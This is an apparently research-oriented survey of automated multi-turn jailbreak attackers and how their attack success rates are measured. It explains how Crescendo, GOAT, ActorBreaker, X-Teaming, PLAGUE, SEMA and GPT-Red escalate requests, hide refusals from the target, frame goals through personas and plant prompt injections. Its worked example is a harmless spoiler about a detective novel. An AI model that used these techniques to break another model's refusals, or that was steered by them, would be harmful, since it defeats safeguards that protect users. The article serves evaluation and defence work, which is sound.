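# Automated Multi-Turn Attacker Agents as Instruments for Measuring the Robustness of Language Models

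## What an automated attacker measures and how a run is scored

An automated multi-turn attacker is a language model, together with its instructions and supporting code, that converses with another language model, the target, over several turns and tries to make it produce content it should refuse to give. Researchers and developers give the attacker a list of harmful goals and report the share it achieves. They treat that share as a measure of the target's robustness, meaning how well its refusals hold up under attack. This is a form of red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

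Developers fine-tune a model to recognize harmful requests and decline them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism. The model may still be able to produce the harmful content, and a jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets it to do so. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes jailbreaks as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

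A message that asks outright for something harmful is the easy case for this kind of training because all of the harm is in one message. A conversation can spread the same goal over many messages that each look harmless. The early ones set up an innocent context and collect related material, so by the time the real request arrives, the model has already accepted the framing and perhaps written half of the answer. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, that many safety mechanisms work best on explicit intent in a single turn and less well on a goal assembled over a long context. Testers can't write the full test in advance, because a sensible fifth message depends on the fourth reply, so they need something that reads each reply and responds to it.

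### The loop

A run involves a target, an attacker agent and a judge. The target is the model or system being tested for robustness. The attacker agent writes the messages, and consists of an ordinary language model, called the attacker model, and code that tracks the conversation and determines what happens next. The judge, usually another language model or a trained classifier but sometimes a person, determines whether a reply meets the goal.

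Write x for the goal and Hₜ₋₁ for the conversation before turn t, that is, the list of earlier messages and replies. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, one pass through the loop then has four steps:

1. qₜ ∼ G(π, x, Hₜ₋₁, e₁ … eₜ₋₁). The attacker model G draws the next message from the strategy π (a persona, say, or a planned sequence of topics), the goal, the conversation so far and the judge's earlier signals.
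2. rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁). The target M replies with the earlier conversation in view.
3. eₜ = E(rₜ, x). The judge E compares the reply with the goal and returns a signal, which may be a yes or no, a refusal flag or a grade from 1 to 5.
4. aₜ = C(Hₜ, eₜ). The flow control C picks the next action: advance to a new turn, retry the current one, restart, or stop.

The attack is multi-turn because of the Hₜ₋₁ in the second step. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly revises one prompt. The attacker model's input includes all its failed attempts, but the target receives each new prompt as the first message of a new conversation. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, call such attacks iterative and distinguish them from attacks that exploit the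 conversation itself.

A study can use the judge twice. Inside the loop, the judge's signal steers the attacker agent, and after the run, its verdict enters the statistics. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, write the usual stopping rule as T = min({t : sₜ ≥ η} ∪ {Tₘₐₓ}), where sₜ is the in-loop score. The conversation ends at the first turn whose score reaches the threshold η, or at the turn limit Tₘₐₓ if none does. An attacker agent with no judge inside the loop normally runs to the limit every time. Their own attacker, SEMA-Auto, is an exception because they trained its model to end the conversation by itself.

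### Counting one attempt

Suppose the target is a library's reading assistant whose instructions forbid it from revealing the ending of an invented detective novel. The goal x is to make it name the culprit. The judge grades replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (goal reached), and the budget allows five turns, with two retries per turn.

The attacker agent first asks what the village in the novel is like. The target describes it, the judge returns 2, and flow control advances. The second message asks which characters had quarrelled with the victim. The target lists four people, and the judge returns 3. The third message asks which of the four has no alibi. The target declines, the judge returns 1, and flow control selects a retry. The code deletes the refused exchange from the conversation, and the attacker model rewrites the message as a question about how the author uses alibis in general, which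 the target answers. On the fourth turn, the attacker agent asks for a short essay for readers who have finished the book. The essay names the gardener, the judge returns 5, and the attempt stops.

That attempt took four turns and five interactions. A turn is a message and reply that stay in the conversation, while an interaction is any exchange with the target, including the one that the code discarded. *SoK* (2026), a systematization of multi-turn jailbreaks, makes the same distinction, capping turns at N and queries to the target at the sum of K₁ to K_N, where Kₜ is the number of parallel conversations at turn t. Studies that report only turns can make an attacker seem to need fewer interactions than it does. Feng and colleagues report an average of 2.7 turns for both SEMA-Auto and an older attacker, Chain of Attack, but warn that the figure for Chain of Attack excludes the turns it deleted.

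An attempt starts with an empty conversation and runs until the stopping rule ends it. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on defending against multi-turn attacks, tests two well-known attackers and gives each three attempts per goal. Each of these attempts ends at a jailbreak or at a turn limit, which is seven for one attacker and ten for the other. Restarts complicate the count because they abandon the current conversation without ending the attempt, so an attacker agent allowed many restarts can fit into one attempt what another study would count as several.

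### From verdicts to a rate

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals that the judge marks as reached under a stated budget. The name misleads a little. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, it suggests a share of attacks, whereas what studies usually report is a share of goals, and one goal may have absorbed many attacks. ASR@k makes the repetition explicit. If Sⱼ(x) is 1 when attempt j reaches goal x and 0 otherwise, then over n goals

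ASR@k = (1/n) · Σₓ max(S₁(x), …, Sₖ(x)).

ASR@k counts a goal as achieved if at least one of its k attempts succeeds, so it cannot fall as k grows, and it can rise quickly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65% of the time.

The label ASR@1 doesn't specify how many turns an attempt may take or which reply the judge reads. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which trains a multi-turn attacker, uses it for a single attempt of at most five turns, while Feng and colleagues allow up to ten. Feng and colleagues score only the last reply for ASR@1, and report separately how often any reply within the first ten turns succeeded. Against Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, GOAT, an attacker with no judge in its loop, scores 5.0% when only the last reply counts and 66.7% when any reply does. GOAT often obtained the content and then kept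 talking, and the final reply no longer contained it.

The goals mostly come from benchmarks, most often HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues drew up its 510 harmful behaviours, guided by the published use policies of four AI companies. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 involve images. The text behaviours include 200 "standard" ones, self-contained requests in areas such as cybercrime, disinformation and harassment. Multi-turn studies commonly use 159 of these, so a single goal moves the ASR by about 0.6 percentage points. HarmBench also supplies a fine-tuned Llama 2 classifier as a judge. It counts a success when the target exhibits the behaviour or clearly tries to, so broken code still counts if it is a real attempt at the forbidden program. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a target's willingness from its competence, since otherwise a weak model would look safe merely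 because it does bad work.

### Finding one failure and estimating a rate

Red teaming can serve two purposes, which need different evidence. The first is to produce what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", a single conversation in which the target does something it should not. If the final reply really is harmful, it hardly matters how the tester got it or how many attempts were discarded along the way, and a developer can start on a fix right away.

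A rate generalises from the conversations that took place to those that would take place under the same conditions, so the conditions are part of the claim: the goals, the attacker agent, the number of tries and the judge. The quantity that a rate is meant to estimate is called its estimand. Changing the attacker agent changes the target's rate, often by more than the difference between two targets. Feng and colleagues ran a range of attackers against three recent commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives a selection of their results as ASR@1 on the 159 HarmBench goals, in percent.

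| Attacker | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Crescendo | 9.4 | 14.5 | 3.8 |
| X-Teaming | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| SEMA (trained against each target) | 40.9 | 54.1 | 26.4 |
| SEMA-Auto (trained against each target) | 53.5 | 66.0 | 38.4 |

The measured attack success rate against GPT-6 Astra ranges from 0% to 38.4%, or from no goals to 61, depending on the attacker. The attackers' effort was unequal, because SEMA and SEMA-Auto had practised on the model they attacked and the other three had not. Still, a reader who saw only the GOAT row would have concluded that Astra was close to unbreakable. Judge errors aside, a measured rate is a lower bound on what the best available attacker could achieve and provides little information about the upper bound.

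A success rate depends on both the attacker and the target, so changing the attacker can also change how targets rank. Two respected attackers, Crescendo and X-Teaming, rank Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. Crescendo succeeds on 23 goals against Haiku and 6 against Astra, while X-Teaming succeeds on none against Haiku and 10 against Astra. These counts are small and come from single attempts, so some of the reversal may be chance. Mazeika and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in 2024, when they ran 18 mostly single-turn methods against 33 models and defences. They found that every attack did badly against at least one model and that every model did badly against at least one attack.

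### From prompt lists to whole conversations

Much of the early red-teaming material came from people. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 red-team attacks, and users later traded ready-made jailbreak templates, ten of which Chao and colleagues took as their human baseline. Such a list is easy to rerun but cannot adapt to the target's replies. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write test questions for another and a classifier to pick out tens of thousands of offensive replies. PAIR followed in 2023 with an attacker model that revises its prompts after refusals, using up to 90 queries per goal. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP, which branches into several variants of a prompt at each step and prunes the unpromising ones before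 they reach the target. Both methods still searched for a single successful prompt. The shift to whole conversations came in 2024 with Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Russinovich and colleagues, who automated it, remarked that all benchmarks of the time covered only single-turn jailbreaks. Chain of Attack and GOAT appeared the same year, and X-Teaming in 2025.

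### What can shift a reading

The published success rates of these attackers are hard to compare because each attacker has its own budget, judge and retry rules. Zhang and colleagues separated five of the attackers into their parts and changed one thing at a time. The effect of the budget varied widely between attackers. With up to 50 interactions and its original settings, X-Teaming achieved 56.6% of the goals against OpenAI's GPT-5, but with 10 interactions and no restarts it achieved 31.8%. Crescendo stayed at about 24% under both. Changing the judge could have an even larger effect. One attacker's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree on each success. With budget and judge held fixed, most of the remaining variation came from how the attacker agent generates its messages, with smaller contributions from the rewriting of failed messages and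 from flow control.

The measured rate also depends on parts of the instrument that the experiment did not cover. A more capable attacker model may write better messages, or it may refuse to write them. ASR@k depends by definition on the number of attempts, and two runs with identical settings can give different results because attacker models usually sample their messages at random. The target also needs to be specified, since a commercial service may add filters to the model, in which case the rate describes the whole system. The list of goals can distort the rate if it includes harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from one large published comparison and found one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model has no reason to refuse. Coverage of strategies is harder to check, because a transcript shows only the approaches that the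 attacker agent tried. A low rate could mean either that the target withstood the right approach or that the attacker never tried it.

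## Attackers that escalate step by step or work through actors

Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, GOAT and ActorBreaker appeared in 2024 and early 2025, and later studies often use them as baselines. In all five, the attacker agent sends a message, receives a reply and chooses its next move. They differ in how the agent gets from a harmless opening to the goal and how it responds when the target refuses.

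### Building on the target's last reply

Crescendo starts with a general question related to the goal, then repeatedly asks for a little more, referring each time to what the target has just written. In the example of the library assistant and its detective novel, a tester might ask about the village, then about the second family on the assistant's list, then for a scene from that family's point of view. The tester's messages contain almost nothing objectionable because they only refer to content the target has supplied.

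Russinovich and colleagues first did this by hand and then automated it in a tool called Crescendomation. The tool takes a goal, access to the target, an attacker model, a judge, and limits on the number of rounds and runs. The attacker model begins with a description of the technique and some examples of successful conversations. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model summarises the target's last reply and writes the next question.
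2. The target answers with the conversation so far in view.
3. A refusal judge checks whether the target declined or a content filter intervened. If so, the code deletes the question from the target's conversation but keeps it, marked as refused, in the attacker model's notes. The attacker model then tries something else, up to ten times per run.
4. If the target did answer, a judge returns a verdict, a percentage for how much of the goal the reply achieves, and an explanation. The attacker model sees the verdict and the percentage before it writes again.

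The tool outputs a conversation and a verdict. The paper describes a cycle that continues until the attack succeeds, but the published pseudocode has no line that ends a run early. A refused question also uses up a round in the pseudocode. Anyone who rebuilds the tool has to decide how to handle both cases, and later studies have used the name Crescendo for versions with different settings.

The judge sometimes found that a reply completed the task but did not label it a success, because doing so would violate the judge's safety rules. Russinovich and colleagues added a second judge that checks the first one's explanation and can reverse the verdict.

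In their main test, GPT-4 was the attacker model, the judge and one of the two targets. The tool ran ten times on each of 50 goals from AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests, with up to ten rounds per run. Against GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of the runs succeeded, and 98% of the goals had at least one successful run. Against the newer GPT-5, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of only about 24%.

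Referring to the target's own words can work better than asking directly. Russinovich and colleagues ran a small experiment on Llama 2 70B in which they tried to get a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which is a rough proxy. After two lead-in questions about the history of swearing, a request for a paragraph using "it" had an estimated compliance of 99.9%. When the request named the word instead, the estimate fell below 1%.

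*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers a possible explanation for why Crescendo works, based on a comparison of models' internal representations of Crescendo conversations and single requests. The models represented the exchange as less harmful when they saw the earlier turns than when they saw a single request. If each new message lacks explicit harm, the model's representation may stay in the region associated with harmless conversation until the last request arrives.

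Crescendo usually fails by drifting off course. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the lack of an overall plan, since an attacker that writes one turn at a time can move into side topics or keep repeating harmless exchanges. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) print questions from a run against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which the attacker model acknowledged a safety concern and, by the tenth question, was asking about the history of safety methods in chemistry. Such a run is counted as a successful defense by the target, even though the attacker had stopped pursuing its goal. Some of the tool's other failures were also due to its own limits. On a sample of 100 HarmBench goals, it failed on nine against GPT-4, and Russinovich and colleagues then achieved all nine by hand.

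### Planning the escalation in advance

A plan written before the conversation starts is one remedy for drift. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, have a language model write several complete chains of questions for a goal, with topics that move steadily closer to it. The attacker agent picks one chain and sends its questions one at a time. After each reply it decides what to do next by measuring similarity in meaning, using a text-comparison model called SimCSE. It computes three numbers:

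- S(t), the similarity between the goal and the target's current reply
- S′(t), the similarity between the goal and the reply that the same message gets in an empty conversation
- S(t−1), the similarity between the goal and the target's previous reply

If S(t) is higher than both S(t−1) and S′(t), the conversation is helping and the attacker agent moves to the next turn. If S(t) < S(t−1) < S′(t), the message works better without the history, so the agent backtracks by dropping the last turn. In all other cases, the attacker model rewrites the current message in light of the reply. The run ends when a judge decides that a reply is unsafe and addresses the goal, or after 20 iterations. Computing S′(t) requires a separate reply from the target, so each step takes two interactions, only one of which appears in the conversation.

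Yang and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, a small open model, to plan and carry out attacks, and allowed it five turns. On 50 AdvBench goals against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also the judge, the attack success rate was 28% with a fixed plan and 68% when the attacker revised the plan during the conversation.

The weak point is the steering signal, similarity, because a reply can be about the goal without helping to achieve it. A polite explanation of why the library assistant won't name the culprit mentions the book, the murder and the ending, so it might well be scored as progress. Yang and colleagues support their assumption with 12 plotted examples from hand-written chains, in which similarity generally rose from turn to turn. Ren and colleagues ran Chain of Attack themselves and saw the messages move away from the goal as conversations went on. They measured a success rate of 18.8% against GPT-4o.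 Zhang and colleagues measured 92.5% against the same model, allowing up to 50 interactions and keeping the method's own lenient judge.

The attacker in *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also plans ahead, but it plans the strength of each request. The name comes from a finding in psychology that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In a classic 1966 study, people who had put up a small sign for safe driving were much more willing to accept a big, ugly one. The abbreviation FITD is ambiguous because *Foot In The Door* (2024) had already used it for a separate method.

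The input is a goal and a number of levels, normally 12. The attacker model writes one request per level, from harmless to fully harmful, and the attacker agent sends them in order. When the target refuses a request, the code deletes it and checks the target's reply to the last accepted request. If that reply fell short of the request, the attacker agent points this out and asks the target to revise it. If the reply was adequate, the step between the two requests was probably too large, so the attacker model writes an intermediate request and rephrases it if the target refuses again. For the detective novel, the accepted request might be "Which characters had a motive?" and the refused one "Who did it?". The intermediate request could be "Which motive does the author develop most fully?"

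With GPT-4o-mini as the attacker and three attempts per goal, the method averaged a 94% success rate across seven targets on the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, another standard list. When Weng and colleagues removed the repairs to test the plan alone, the rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 98% to 59%.

They then cut levels from the conversation. Dropping the early, mild requests weakened the attack only slightly, but jumping from the third level straight to the twelfth weakened it a lot. The small effect of dropping early requests seems at odds with the swearing experiment, where leaving out the opening question cut estimated compliance to 17.3%. The two results may be compatible, since every question in a three-question conversation is a large step.

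When Foot-in-the-Door fails, it tends to end in something milder than the goal. It was the attacker that lost most of its measured success when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. They suspect that judges designed for one attack overfit to it and inflate its score. Bridging may also contribute, because after several softened requests the final reply can answer the softened version, and a lenient judge may count it as a success.

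### Picking a technique at every turn

GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester) follows no preset sequence of steps. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) wanted to imitate ordinary users who try tricks they have seen online and switch when one doesn't work. They give the attacker model a goal and seven named techniques, each with a definition and examples. Some techniques wrap the request in a fictional scenario or a persona. Others try to dictate how the reply begins or forbid common refusal phrases, and still others mix safe requests with the unsafe one.

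At each turn the attacker model writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about how far the conversation has progressed, a strategy for the next message, and the message itself. The code sends only the message to the target and keeps the rest for the attacker model. A tester can add a technique by describing it in plain language, without retraining.

The attacker agent deletes nothing from the conversation, so the target's earlier refusals stay in its context. The conversation runs for five turns unless the target's context window fills up first. A judge evaluates the replies only after the conversation ends, and counts the attack as a success if any reply is unsafe.

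The original tests of GOAT used a "helpful-only" attacker model, which its developers had trained to comply whether or not a request is safe. On JailbreakBench, GOAT achieved 97% of the goals against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo in at least one of ten conversations per goal. Pavlova and colleagues also found that GOAT did better than Crescendo when each could make five requests to the target. That limit suits GOAT's design but stops Crescendo early, since Ren and colleagues counted an average of 11.8 interactions per goal for Crescendo.

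GOAT's failures come mostly from the attacker model, which has to follow long instructions and sometimes responds to its own strategy instead of carrying it out. A poor opening can also leave it too little time to recover within the five turns. Having seven techniques available does not guarantee a varied test. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker model overwhelmingly opened with a hypothetical scenario and used the techniques more evenly only later.

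### Going through people and things linked to the goal

Ren and colleagues argue that fixed templates and hand-picked examples make an attacker repeat similar conversations. Their attacker, first called ActorAttack and later ActorBreaker, looks for new routes to each goal. It draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, in which objects and institutions count as actors alongside people.

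Given a goal, the attacker model lists actors of six types, based on whether they are involved in creating, carrying out, distributing, receiving, facilitating or regulating the thing in question. For the ending of the detective novel, these might include the author's notebooks (creation), a film version (distribution), a newspaper critic (reception) and the publisher's rule about spoilers (regulation). The attacker model then picks one actor and plans a chain of topics from that actor to the goal.

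Next, the attacker writes the full sequence of questions before contacting the target, inventing the target's answers as it goes. Ren and colleagues call this self-talk. They assume that models trained on similar data will answer the same question in similar ways.

The attacker agent can send the finished questions as they are or adjust them as it goes. When it adjusts them, a monitor model checks each reply. If the target lacks information about the actor, the code abandons that conversation and turns to the next actor. If the target refuses, the code removes the question and the monitor model rewrites it in less sensitive words. The judge scores the last reply of the conversation, and a score of 5 out of 5 ends the attempt. Otherwise, the attacker agent tries another actor, until none are left.

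With GPT-4o as the attacker model, three actors per goal and up to five questions per actor, ActorBreaker achieved 84.5% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, and 80.5% without any adjustment. The difference may be this small because GPT-4o was predicting its own replies. Across five targets, adjustment added four percentage points for each of the two OpenAI models and between 10.5 and 13 points for the three models from Anthropic and Meta. This pattern fits the idea that a model best predicts the replies of related models, but five targets are too few to establish it.

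The contribution of the actors themselves is less clear. Ren and colleagues show that success rises as they add types of actor, and conclude that different types expose different weaknesses. But each type added three more actors and therefore more conversations, so success would probably have risen even if the types were interchangeable. *SoK* tested parts of the method separately and found that gains from extra actors level off, while removing the reasoning chain between actor and goal substantially lowers success on every target tested. On that evidence, a gradual path matters more than the choice of starting point.

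When the method fails, it is usually because the attacker writes so much in advance. The target may have no information about the actor, which usually shows at the first question, or its real answers may differ from the invented ones, so later questions no longer fit.

### What is planned, what is improvised and what the target has to do

| Attacker | Fixed for every goal | Written before the conversation | Written during the conversation | Assumption about the target |
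|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Description of the technique, sample conversations | Nothing | Every message | It gives great weight to its own recent text |
| Chain of Attack | Similarity rules | One chain of questions | Rewrites when similarity stops rising | Its replies come closer to the goal in meaning as its resistance weakens |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Number of levels, two kinds of repair | One request per level | Bridging requests, requests to revise a reply | A small concession makes a larger one more likely |
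| GOAT | Seven techniques | Nothing | Every message and the choice of technique | Techniques known from single prompts also work within a conversation |
| ActorBreaker | Six types of actor | Actors, topic chains and all questions | Optional rewrites after a refusal | It knows the actors and answers roughly as the attacker model predicts |

Zhang and colleagues sort four of these attackers in a similar way, leaving out GOAT. In their scheme, X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating models, generates a new strategy for each goal and also writes its messages in response to the conversation. Of the other three, only ActorBreaker does the first and only Crescendo does the second.

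A target that breaks any one of these assumptions can score well without being robust in general. A service that keeps no conversation history resists Crescendo almost automatically, as Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge, but a single clever prompt may still succeed against it. A target that lacks information about obscure books and minor officials will resist ActorBreaker because of that gap. A target that refuses more readily after its first refusal could do well against GOAT, which leaves refusals in the conversation, but worse against the four attackers that can delete them.

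Planning questions in advance allows a fairer comparison between targets. A tester can send ActorBreaker's unadjusted questions word for word to every target, so any difference in the results comes from the targets, apart from randomness in their replies and errors by the judge. An attacker that improvises gives each target a different test, but it usually comes closer to showing how far a particular target can be pushed. When Russinovich and colleagues took Crescendo questions from successful runs on other models and replayed them against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the questions still achieved many of the attack goals. Conversations written for the specific target did better, partly because some of the replayed questions referred to replies that the new target had never given.

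## Attackers made of several models and attackers trained for the task

In the five attackers above, an ordinary language model mostly follows a method that researchers wrote. Later attackers either divide the work between several models or train one model on the results of its own attacks. Both approaches usually raise the measured success rate. Training also changes what the rate means, because the attacker has learned from a particular target and judge.

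### Four roles in X-Teaming

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the attacker agent into a planner, an attacker, a verifier and a prompt optimiser. Before the conversation starts, the planner, GPT-4o, writes plans in batches of ten, using the earlier batches to avoid repetition. Each plan contains a persona, a context, an overall approach and a list of steps that lead turn by turn from a neutral topic to the goal. For the detective novel, one plan might use a theatre director adapting the book for the stage, and another a librarian preparing a reading group.

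The attacker, Qwen 2.5 32B, carries out one plan at a time and adapts its messages to the replies. After each reply, the verifier, again GPT-4o, returns a score from 1 to 5. If the score is at least as high as the previous one, the conversation moves to the next step of the plan. If the score falls, the optimiser rewrites the message, up to four times.

The optimiser uses TextGrad, a method that imitates how neural networks learn. In ordinary training, a gradient is a list of numbers that indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error. TextGrad replaces the numbers with written feedback from a language model, which explains why the message did badly and then revises it. If the library assistant refuses the director's question about the final scene, the feedback might be that the question came too early, and the new version might ask how the author builds suspense in the last chapter.

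If a plan runs out before any reply scores 5, the planner adds steps until the conversation reaches its turn limit. A score of 5 at any turn counts as a success.

X-Teaming achieved 94.3% of the HarmBench test goals against GPT-4o, 87.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3, using ten plans per goal and up to seven turns. Its best-known figure, 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, isn't comparable with these three because it came from a larger configuration with 50 plans, ten turns and five rewriting attempts. The larger configuration achieved only 67.9% against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

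When GPT-4o was the target, it also planned the attacks and judged its own answers. Rahman and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of HarmBench's classifier, and the verdicts matched in 84.5% of cases on average. The 15.5% disagreement rate is large compared with many of the differences between attackers.

They also varied the settings one at a time against a Llama 3 8B model with extra safety training. With ten plans, seven turns and no rewriting, the success rate was 70.7%. Adding one rewriting attempt per turn raised it to 92.7%, as did adding an eighth turn without rewriting. Raising the number of plans to 40 gave 97.6%. Each change allows more exchanges with the target, so the gains may come from extra tries as much as from better planning or feedback. Zhang and colleagues' much lower figures for X-Teaming under a tight budget also suggest that extra tries matter. The percentages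 are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test on 41 goals. If so, the apparent decline from 97.6% with two rewriting attempts to 90.2% with four is a difference of only three goals.

### PLAGUE and its memory

X-Teaming plans each goal afresh. The attacker in *PLAGUE* (2025) keeps what worked and reuses it on later goals. It runs in three phases:

1. The planner writes a short plan that leads to the goal.
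2. The primer carries out every step except the last, to build up a favourable context. A scoring model grades each reply out of ten against the current step of the plan. Below 7, the code removes the exchange from the target's conversation and the attacker tries again.
3. The finisher drops the plan and pursues the goal directly from the prepared context. The scoring model now grades against the goal itself. A score below 3 leads to a deletion and a new try, and a score above 8 ends the attempt in success.

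The finisher can be an existing attacker, and the standard version of PLAGUE uses GOAT.

After a success, the code stores the strategy and the questions that worked, indexed by the meaning of the goal. For a similar goal, it gives the planner up to two stored examples. An agent that has extracted the ending of one detective novel would begin the next novel with questions that had already worked. The memory starts with two strategies adapted from Crescendo. In the version with GOAT, adding the memory raised the success rate against OpenAI's o3 from 58.2% to 66.2%, but against Claude Opus 4.1 only from 31.0% to 31.8%.

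Memory complicates the measurement because the goals are no longer independent trials. The attacker has more experience when it reaches the last goal than it had at the first, so a different order of goals could produce a different success rate. Anyone who wants to repeat the test needs to know the order and the initial contents of the memory.

*PLAGUE* reports attack success rates of 81.4% for o3 and 67.3% for Claude Opus 4.1. These are average scores from a version of StrongREJECT, a judge that gives partial credit depending on how harmful and useful a reply is, so they are not the share of goals on which the attack succeeded. The paper also used a yes-or-no judge. All the results below are for 200 HarmBench goals. Each attempt allowed at most six calls to the target, and the better of two attempts counted.

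| Attacker | o3, average score | o3, yes/no | Opus 4.1, average score | Opus 4.1, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker | 61.6 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 21.7 |
| GOAT | 58.7 | 44.5 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| Crescendo | 37.4 | 31.3 | 48.0 | 35.2 |
| PLAGUE with GOAT | 81.4 | 66.2 | 46.5 | 31.8 |
| PLAGUE with Crescendo | – | – | 67.3 | 46.7 |

ActorBreaker has a higher average score than GOAT against o3 but clearly fewer successes on the yes-or-no count, presumably because it obtains many replies that are partly useful. The standard version of PLAGUE did slightly worse than plain Crescendo against Opus 4.1, and PLAGUE reached its headline figure only with a different finisher. Swapping parts helps to find failures but makes targets harder to compare, since the figures for o3 and Opus 4.1 come from different attackers.

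### SEMA and the reward for staying on topic

X-Teaming and PLAGUE don't change the weights of their models. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker model. SEMA, which came before SEMA-Auto, reads a goal and writes all its messages before the target answers any of them. This makes learning easier because the model searches only through possible messages rather than every combination of messages and replies.

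The main training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. It works only if some of the early outputs are usable. Safety-trained models tend to refuse to write attack plans, and weaker models often get the format wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore first collect well-formed plans from the model itself and fine-tune it only on those, a stage they call self-tuning. A small Llama model that skipped this stage kept refusing and learned no attacks.

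In the second stage, the attacker model writes a group of plans for each goal. The code runs every plan against a training target, and GPT-4.1-mini scores the final reply r against the goal q:

R = ½ · Alignment(r, q) · [Risk(r) + Detail(r)]

All three scores lie between 0 and 1. Training then favours plans that score above their group's average. A separate reward keeps the output in a readable format.

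Alignment multiplies the rest of the reward, so a reply that drifts from the goal gets almost no reward, however detailed it is. Suppose the library assistant writes a thorough essay on how crime writers hide their culprits. If it scores 0.1 for alignment, 0.1 for risk and 0.9 for detail, the reward is 0.05. A reply that names the gardener and sets out the evidence might score 1, 1 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.95.

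When Feng and colleagues removed this protection, the alignment score, average success across three targets fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. When they rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms, and never reached a goal even though the targets never refused.

With the full reward, SEMA averaged 80.1% ASR@1 on AdvBench, with 79.9% against Qwen 2.5 3B, 77.2% against Llama 3.1 8B and 83.3% against GPT-4.1-mini. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. Crescendo, the best of the other multi-turn attackers, averaged 39.9%. Llama 3.1 8B was both the attacker model and the training target, so SEMA had been trained against one of the three models it was tested on. Feng and colleagues had also used 80% of the AdvBench goals in training. That seems to have mattered little, because the average was still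 75.0% on HarmBench, which they kept out of training.

SEMA's reward applies to the plan as a whole, so a useless message in a successful plan gets as much credit as the decisive one. *Not All Turns Matter* tries to correct this. During training, its method removes one earlier exchange from a successful conversation, asks the target for a new final reply and checks whether the attack still works. In an initial test, 52.9% of the removed exchanges were unnecessary. The method gives more credit to exchanges whose removal makes the final reply less harmful. In failed conversations, it penalises messages that are too harmful too early or that stray from the goal.

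Training can make a small model a much stronger attacker. With five turns and one attempt per goal, an untrained Qwen 2.5 3B had an average success rate of 29.0% across three targets and three sets of goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 72.4%, and the corrected credit raised it to 85.0%. Crescendo, with the much larger GPT-4o writing its messages, averaged 28.7% under the same turn limit.

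### Self-play and validity checks in GPT-Red

OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that they used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5-series model. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, planting instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. It usually tests drafts on the target and then submits one final text, so it is closer to PAIR than to Crescendo. Its training also covers jailbreaks, including some that take several turns, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it has had less practice with these.

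GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defender models train at the same time. One round goes as follows:

1. The code picks a task for the defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may insert text.
2. The attacker tries drafts on the defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks test whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
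4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing its original task, so it gains little by refusing everything.
6. Both models update.

As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. In an early experiment against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. Training against a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow range of attacks.

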